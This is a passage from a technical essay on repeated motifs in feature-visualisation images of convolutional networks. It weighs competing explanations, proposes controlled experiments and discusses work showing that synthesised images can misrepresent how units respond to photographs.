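| ResNet50 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1 | 66.1 | 100.0 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 58.7 | 70.6 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

The two older methods score low even though both maximise the logit of the intended class. An image can raise that logit and still be misclassified if it raises another class's logit further. ResNet50 labelled MACO's image of a Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Repeated texture could plausibly resemble a reef, though the paper doesn't test whether repetition caused the errors.

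VITAL has a built-in advantage when images are scored by the original network, because its images are made to match that network's responses to real photographs of the class. The same applies to the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the features of synthesised images are from those of real ones. On ResNet50, VITAL had an FID of 59, compared with 361 for MACO and 422 for the Fourier method. The difference is also large when the images are scored with CLIP, which is a more independent test.

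In the user study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images of hidden units matched photographs that activated those units, and described images without being told the class. VITAL did best in all three parts. For the descriptions, the researchers used a text model to score similarity to the correct class, and VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods.

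In a second study, 42 people answered multiple-choice questions about which images matched a unit. For classes, they were right 100% of the time with VITAL, 93% with MACO and 90% with the Fourier method. People could evidently recognise most of the subjects despite the repetition. Participants weren't asked to count copies in either study, and the paper's other scores don't measure repetition separately.

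### What the drop in repetition shows

VITAL's images look much less repetitive, but this doesn't identify what caused the repeats in older images. The method removes the incentive to maximise a response and adds information about real photographs. Removing a summed objective should help if that objective caused the repeats, but limiting the number of strong responses could also suppress repeats that came from mixed facets, spare room on the canvas or a grid in the gradient.

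DeepInversion, an older method in the same paper, also uses statistics of the network's responses to real images, but it still maximises the class output. On ResNet50, its images were less repetitive than those of MACO and the Fourier method. This suggests that natural statistics can reduce repetition without removing the incentive to maximise, but the methods differ in other ways, and this comparison was also made by eye.

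The reference photographs also determine much of what appears in VITAL's images. When the researchers contaminated the reference set with 20 images from other classes, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 67% to 47%. So an image may contain one lighthouse because the reference photographs did, rather than because a second would lower the network's activation.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the underlying conflict mathematically. They call activation maximisation "mode-seeking", because it looks for one peak instead of showing the range of images that activate a unit. Their alternative is to sample images from

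$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among natural images, $s(x)$ is the unit's response, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the response counts. Among all distributions with the same average response, this one stays closest to natural images.

The formula also applies to copies, although the paper doesn't use it that way. Suppose natural images with nine lighthouses are a thousand times rarer than those with one, and each lighthouse adds 1 to the response. Eight extra lighthouses then multiply the odds of nine against one by $e^{8\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight given to the response. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 55, and images with one lighthouse remain about 18 times as common as images with nine. With $\beta = 1$, the same unit and photographs give a factor of about 2,980, and images with nine lighthouses become about three times as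 common as images with one.

Checking this on a real network would require counting the copies at different values of $\beta$. The paper's criteria are response strength and closeness to natural images. The literature, including the work from 2026, still seems to lack direct measurements of repetition.

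## Controls that separate the explanations

The four explanations predict different results when only one part of the procedure changes. In most published comparisons, researchers change several settings at once and judge repetition by eye, which makes the explanations hard to tell apart.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it were the only cause. An anti-aliased network smooths its responses before each stride, which should remove the uneven gradient. "Proposed here" means the experiment is a suggestion and doesn't come from a published study.

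| Change | Training images | Receptive field | Stride grid | Summed objective | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel to single-position objective | Several copies remain inside the field if photographs show groups | No copies outside the field | Fine grid remains inside the field | One copy | Published without counts |
| Larger canvas | Learned spacing stays the same | More copies, same spacing | More copies, same spacing | More copies, any spacing | Published in part; spacing test proposed here |
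| Wider jitter | No change | No change | Copies stop lining up with the grid | No change | Published as on or off; varying the range proposed here |
| Different starting image | Facet may change | Similar spacing | Copies return to the grid | Copies form in new places | Published; shifting the noise proposed here |
| Trained to random weights | Recognisable motif disappears | Some pattern may repeat, at a different scale | Grid remains | Some pattern still repeats | Published for one layer; deep channels proposed here |
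| Strided to anti-aliased network | No change | Little change | Grid disappears | No change | Published for gradients; motifs proposed here |

No single change separates all four explanations. For example, a larger canvas gives the same result whether the receptive field or the stride grid sets the spacing between motifs.

The closest published work on changing the objective is the 2015 study of node specificity and the VGG-19 experiments by Cadena and colleagues. Both compared maximising activation at one position with maximising it at many, but Cadena and colleagues also enlarged the canvas at the same time.

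The published comparisons only show results with and without jitter. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* includes one such comparison for DeepDream, and Mahendran and Vedaldi show another for AlexNet's "tree frog" output, where jitter gave larger and crisper structures. Larger structures leave room for fewer copies, so a lower count after adding jitter wouldn't necessarily mean that the grid had caused the repeats.

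In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues started runs from real photographs, and the results suggest that the starting image has more control over which facet appears than over how many copies appear.

For random weights, the sinusoid theorem covers only a single layer. Saxe and colleagues mention that an earlier group had used gradient descent to compute the best inputs for such units and had often found sinusoids. A random channel many layers deep could behave differently.

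The evidence on strides concerns fine grid patterns in gradients and generated images. To test whether strides also affect motif repetition, one could run activation maximisation on a strided and an anti-aliased version of the same classifier and compare how many eyes or lighthouses appear in the images.

### Measuring repetition

To count copies, one can crop one clear copy as a template, slide it over the image and count the separate places where the match exceeds a threshold. Repeating the count at slightly lower and higher thresholds helps because a difference between two conditions isn't convincing if it depends on the threshold. A fixed template matches copies poorly when they vary in size or angle, so people who don't know which settings produced each image can count the copies in those images instead.

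Spacing comes from the autocorrelation, which measures how well an image matches a shifted version of itself:

$$A(d) = \frac{\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)(x_{m+d} - \bar x)}{\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)^2}.$$

Here $x_m$ is the brightness at pixel $m$, $\bar x$ is the average brightness, and $d$ is a two-dimensional shift, with the image wrapping around at the edges. With no shift, $A$ is 1. The spacing is the length of the shortest shift that gives a separate, clear peak in $A$.

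The power spectrum gives the strength of the wave at each frequency. If copies of the motif are $d$ pixels apart across a canvas $W$ pixels wide, the spectrum can have peaks at $W/d$ cycles per canvas and at multiples of that number. On a 224-pixel canvas, a spacing of 56 pixels gives peaks at 4, 8, 12 cycles and so on, while a 4-pixel checkerboard gives one at 56 cycles. Since 56 is a multiple of 4, sharply drawn motifs can contribute to the same peak as the checkerboard.

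The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation (apart from a scaling factor), so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. Neither helps much with MACO's images, because their spectrum is fixed, so one has to count the repeated motifs instead.

The remaining measurement is the position of the copies relative to the stride grid. Let $u_j$ be the horizontal position of the centre of copy $j$, and $s$ the stride. If the grid determines where copies settle, the remainders after dividing each $u_j$ by $s$ should cluster. One measure of this is

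$$R = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{2\pi i u_j/s}\right|,$$

which is 1 if all $n$ copies have the same remainder and close to 0 if the remainders spread evenly. The same calculation works for vertical positions.

The copies in one image aren't independent observations. If they form a regular lattice, the position of one copy and the spacing determine all the others. A safer method is to make many images from different starting noise and take one randomly chosen copy from each. With 20 images, $R$ exceeds about 0.39 by chance 5% of the time.

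### Why spacing alone proves little

A convolutional network has several strides, so at least one will often fit the measured spacing. Half of all whole-number spacings are multiples of 2, and a quarter are multiples of 4. If the measurement can be off by one pixel, three-quarters of all spacings fit a multiple of 4 and three-eighths fit a multiple of 8.

The usual canvas width of 224 pixels makes coincidences even more likely. Since 224 is 7 × 32, dividing it into 2, 4, 7, 8 or 14 equal gaps gives spacings of 112, 56, 32, 28 or 16 pixels, all multiples of 4. Four evenly spaced copies on a canvas that wraps around are 56 pixels apart, which is also a multiple of 8, whatever caused them.

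### How far jitter must reach

In the version of jitter that Mahendran and Vedaldi define, the program draws a horizontal and a vertical offset at random from 0 to $T-1$ pixels at each step. If the image changes little over a few steps, this roughly averages the gradient over $T$ alignments in each direction. The slowest wave in a grid of period $s$ then keeps a fraction

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi T/s)}{T\sin(\pi/s)}\right|$$

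of its original strength. For three periods, the formula gives:

| Number of offsets $T$ | 4-pixel grid | 8-pixel grid | 16-pixel grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no jitter) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 65% | 91% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Jitter of 0 to 3 pixels removes a 4-pixel checkerboard but leaves 91% of a 16-pixel pattern. The finished image can look clean even though the coarse grid, which is more likely to affect where large motifs appear, is almost intact. An experiment to test whether the grid causes the repetition therefore needs jitter that spans the channel's total stride.

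Switching off jitter alone may not keep the grid in one place, because the default settings in *Feature Visualization* also scale the image by up to 5% and rotate it by up to 5 degrees at each step. At the middle of an edge of a 224-pixel canvas, scaling and rotation can move the picture by about 6 and 10 pixels respectively. A run without jitter has to leave out both as well.

In a test with a single-position objective, jitter should stay well below the distance between copies of the motif. Shifting the image under one fixed position has much the same effect as measuring several positions in an unshifted image. If the offsets span more than the distance between copies, the objective again averages over enough of the canvas to reward several copies.

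### The shift test

The shift test proposed here checks whether copies of the motif follow the starting noise or stay on the stride grid. The test takes the starting noise from a finished run, shifts it sideways by a few pixels and repeats the optimisation with the same settings. Pixels that leave one side of the canvas should re-enter on the other, so the noise keeps the same content. Jitter, scaling and rotation should be off because they weaken any effect of the grid.

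The size of the shift matters. If the total stride is 16 pixels, moving the noise by exactly 16 gives the network the same problem one grid position further along, except near the borders. The copies should move by 16 pixels with or without any influence from the grid. A shift of 5 pixels is more informative:

| What determines the positions | After a 5-pixel shift | After a 16-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
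| Starting noise | All copies move 5 pixels | All copies move 16 pixels |
| 16-pixel grid | About 11 in 16 stay; the rest move 16 pixels | All copies move 16 pixels |
| 8-pixel grid | About 3 in 8 stay; the rest move 8 pixels | All copies move 16 pixels |
| Canvas borders | No copies move | No copies move |

The fractions assume that each copy starts at a random place and settles at the nearest grid point. The average movement after a 5-pixel shift is then 5 pixels whether the noise or either grid sets the positions, so one has to look at the copies individually. The 16-pixel shift still distinguishes the grid's effect from that of the borders, where padding may hold copies in place.

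A small change to the noise might also send the optimisation towards a completely different image. To check this, one can leave the noise unshifted, add a faint layer of new noise and rerun the optimisation. If the copies move as much as they did in the shift test, that test can't show what determines their positions.

### The copy test

The copy test measures whether the extra copies raise the response. The experimenter covers the copies one at a time, in random order, with background from the same image. After each edit, the experimenter records the class logit or, for a hidden unit, its response. The 2014 deletion experiment recorded only the class confidence, which is less sensitive than the logit near 100%.

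Covering part of an image can lower the logit even if that part contains no copy of the motif. The test therefore needs a control that covers a patch of the same size with no copy in it. The logit with the control patch covered, minus the logit with a copy covered, estimates what the copy itself contributed.

If the logit falls by about the same amount with each deleted copy, the copies contribute separately, as they would to a sum. If it barely falls until only two or three copies remain, the others added little. They may be left over from the starting noise because erasing them would not have raised the logit. If deleting copies raises the logit, the network penalises repetition, so something else in the procedure must have produced it.

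The test is most useful for class logits and single-position objectives, where later layers could penalise a second copy. It is less useful for a channel objective, because distant copies are already known to contribute separately. Moving the copies without changing their number can also show whether their arrangement matters.

A second network can help rule out the stride grid. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for one network and scored them with another that had either different random starting weights or a different architecture. Some images received at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others worked only on the original. Nguyen and colleagues didn't delete copies of the motif in that comparison. If extra copies also raise the logit in a network with different strides, the reward for repetition can't depend entirely on the original network's grid.

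### The data test

The data test uses the 100 or so real photographs that most strongly activate the unit. The experimenter counts the copies of the motif in each photograph, or only those inside the receptive field if the unit is hidden, and then counts the copies in an area of the same size in the synthesised image.

One control is to count the copies of the motif in the synthesised image and in the photographs that most strongly activate the unit. If both typically contain nine, the training images may explain the repetition, but they can't be the whole explanation if the photographs contain one and the synthesised image contains nine. If the strongly activating photographs contain more copies than a random sample of photographs of the same subject, the unit may respond more strongly to groups.

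A match could still be a coincidence. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. The photographs that activate it most would be full of cows, even though the unit doesn't respond to them. Similarly, photographs that activate a unit might contain groups of fruit because the unit responds to the market stall. Deleting the fruit from those photographs and measuring the response, as in the copy test, would show whether the unit responds to the fruit.

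### An invented case

In this invented example, a channel has a total stride of 16 pixels and a receptive field 163 pixels wide, as in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. Its image, made on a 224-pixel canvas that wraps around, has 16 copies of an eye in four rows of four. Each eye is 40 pixels wide, and the average spacing is 56 pixels.

If every gap between neighbouring eyes is exactly 56 pixels, or three and a half strides, the eyes alternate between two positions in the 16-pixel grid. An 8-pixel grid from an earlier layer could still explain that spacing. If the gaps alternate between 48 and 64 pixels, the average is still 56, but every eye sits at the same point in the 16-pixel grid, which would be much better evidence for that grid. This section assumes that every gap is 56 pixels.

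The next step is a 448-pixel canvas. It is important to keep the balance between the objective and the penalty the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide their penalties by the area of the image. If the objective averages the responses, enlarging the canvas doesn't change this balance. If it sums them, the response can grow fourfold while the penalty stays about the same, so the penalty becomes relatively weaker. The example therefore uses an average, which could lead to several results:

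- If there are 64 eyes 56 pixels apart, something local sets the spacing. It could be the receptive field, the grid or a pattern that the unit has learned.
- If there are 16 eyes 112 pixels apart, the number depends on something that doesn't grow with the canvas, such as a fixed energy budget.
- If there are about 36 eyes 75 pixels apart, both kinds of limit probably matter. The unit may accept a range of spacings, with the budget determining which one appears.

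The next control uses the 224-pixel canvas again but maximises the channel's response only at the central position. Now only pixels within the central receptive field, which is 163 pixels wide, affect that response. At the old spacing, a three-by-three grid of eyes would fit inside it.

A single eye would mean that the other copies came from summing over positions. Nine eyes would mean that the unit itself responds more strongly to a repeated pattern, and the data test could then show whether photographs contain that pattern. One clear eye with several faint ones around it would suggest that neighbouring eyes increase the activation slightly but that the sum causes most of the repetition.

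The last step is to shift the starting noise by 5 pixels and repeat the original channel run. If all the eyes move 5 pixels, their positions depend on the noise. If each eye either stays where it was or jumps 8 pixels, an 8-pixel grid constrains their positions. Movements of 6 or 7 pixels would suggest that their positions depend mostly on the noise and weakly on the grid.

The results of the three tests can combine in several ways:

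| 448-pixel canvas | Single position | 5-pixel shift | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 eyes | One eye | All move 5 pixels | The sum rewards copies, and the receptive field limits how closely they fit |
| 64 eyes | One eye | Stay or move 8 pixels | The sum rewards copies, and the grid influences where they settle |
| 64 eyes | Nine eyes | All move 5 pixels | The unit prefers a repeated pattern, and the sum extends it across the canvas |
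| 16 eyes | One eye | All move 5 pixels | The sum rewards copies, but a limit on the whole image restricts their number |

If an image optimised for a unit at a single position contains nine eyes, the photographs that activate the unit most strongly can help explain why. If they also show groups of eyes, the repetition probably comes from the training images. If they show only one or two eyes, the unit may be adding up evidence within its own receptive field, much as a channel objective adds up activation across the canvas. Neither the photographs nor the chosen objective would then fully explain the repeats.

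### What else changes with each control

Regularisers often affect several causes at once, as centre-biased regularisation does. The grid is hard to isolate in DeepDream for similar reasons. According to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, DeepDream optimises many features at once, at many offsets and scales, and all of these seem to help cancel the artefacts.

A Fourier parameterisation can change the number of copies of a motif without changing the objective. It alters the direction of each gradient step, so it can lead the program to a different local maximum. *Feature Visualization* says that it is hard to tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also affects where it ends, and that fair comparisons are hard because each method has its own settings. Comparing images that reach the same response, and repeating each comparison with several step sizes, partly addresses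 this problem.

Changing the canvas size is difficult for class networks with a fixed input size, since taking random crops of a larger canvas can itself reward extra copies. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that AlexNet's fully connected layers are equivalent to convolutions with very large filters. One can therefore slide these layers across a larger canvas and get a class score every 32 pixels. But one must then choose one score or add them up, and adding them introduces a summed objective that the original network didn't have. Networks that average over positions before the class output don't need this change, although they already have a sum inside the logit.

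Replacing trained weights with random ones removes the influence of the training photographs, but it also changes how strongly signals pass from layer to layer, how many responses the rectifiers set to zero, and the effective receptive field, which training can enlarge. Any of these could change the motif's spacing.

A cleaner test would train the same architecture twice, once on photographs of single objects and once on photographs of groups, keeping everything else the same. Tests with random weights should use several sets of weights. Saxe and colleagues found that classification performance could differ greatly between random versions of the same architecture, and they recommend averaging over several.

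Anti-aliasing has side effects too. Smoothing before each stride slightly enlarges the receptive field, and a network retrained with smoothing will learn different filters. Channel 50 in one network may not correspond to channel 50 in the other, so a fair comparison averages the number of copies of the motif over many channels in each network.

### How far the images describe the network's behaviour on photographs

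Even if the controls identify why a synthesised image repeats, the network may process photographs differently. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether it does in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They used the standard method to make 10 images for each of 10 randomly chosen classes, then compared every layer's responses to these images with its responses to photographs. On their similarity scale, 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class.

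The score was close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that an image synthesised for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The synthesised images look unlike the training photographs, but an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain their low similarity scores. The researchers measured the similarity between photographs in two other datasets, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those datasets were much more alike than the synthesised images and their matching photographs.

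Repetition might contribute to the low scores, though the paper doesn't test this. The comparison uses each channel's response at each position, or 802,816 values in the largest layer. An image covered in eyes could activate the same channels as a photograph but at different positions. Objects also appear in different positions in real photographs, so the scale already allows for some of this difference. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from position. Running the comparison separately on images with one copy of the motif and images with many would show whether repetition matters.

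Geirhos and colleagues also altered networks so that the synthesised images changed completely while the networks treated photographs almost as before. In one version, they added a small classifier that outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for a synthesised image. Let $F$ be the response of a unit that detects feathers, $D$ the response of one that detects doughnuts, and $k$ a large constant. The new unit's response is

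$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1-E)\big).$$

The unit responds to feathers in a photograph because the doughnut term is zero, but during activation maximisation the feather term is zero and the program draws a doughnut. When the researchers altered every class output in this way and scrambled which generated image belonged to which class, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A similar circuit could make the program draw the Mona Lisa.

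In another version, which needed no classifier, the researchers added filters to a layer of ResNet-50. These filters stay inactive for photographs but respond to the unusually high activations that activation maximisation produces. All 512 units in the layer then gave nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These networks were deliberately altered, so they aren't evidence that ordinary networks contain such circuits, but they show that an image can be a poor guide to how a unit responds to photographs. In an altered network, the shift test could correctly show that copies follow the starting noise, and the single-position test could show that they come from a sum. But the motif would come from the added filter, so the results would reveal nothing about the unit's normal role.

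The paper's theoretical results show that, for neural networks without further restrictions, knowing which images give the highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, doesn't guarantee a better prediction for other images than guessing the midpoint of those two responses. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often a trained network would mislead someone. Geirhos and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which people used synthesised images to predict, better than chance, which of two photographs would activate a unit more strongly, though real photographs helped them more.

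They recommend using synthesised images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. For repeated motifs, the copy test can provide part of that confirmation if it is applied to photographs as well as synthesised images. If deleting lighthouses from a synthesised image lowers the "beacon" logit, the extra copies were raising it in that image. Testing whether extra lighthouses also raise the logit in photographs requires adding a second lighthouse to a photograph that has one.
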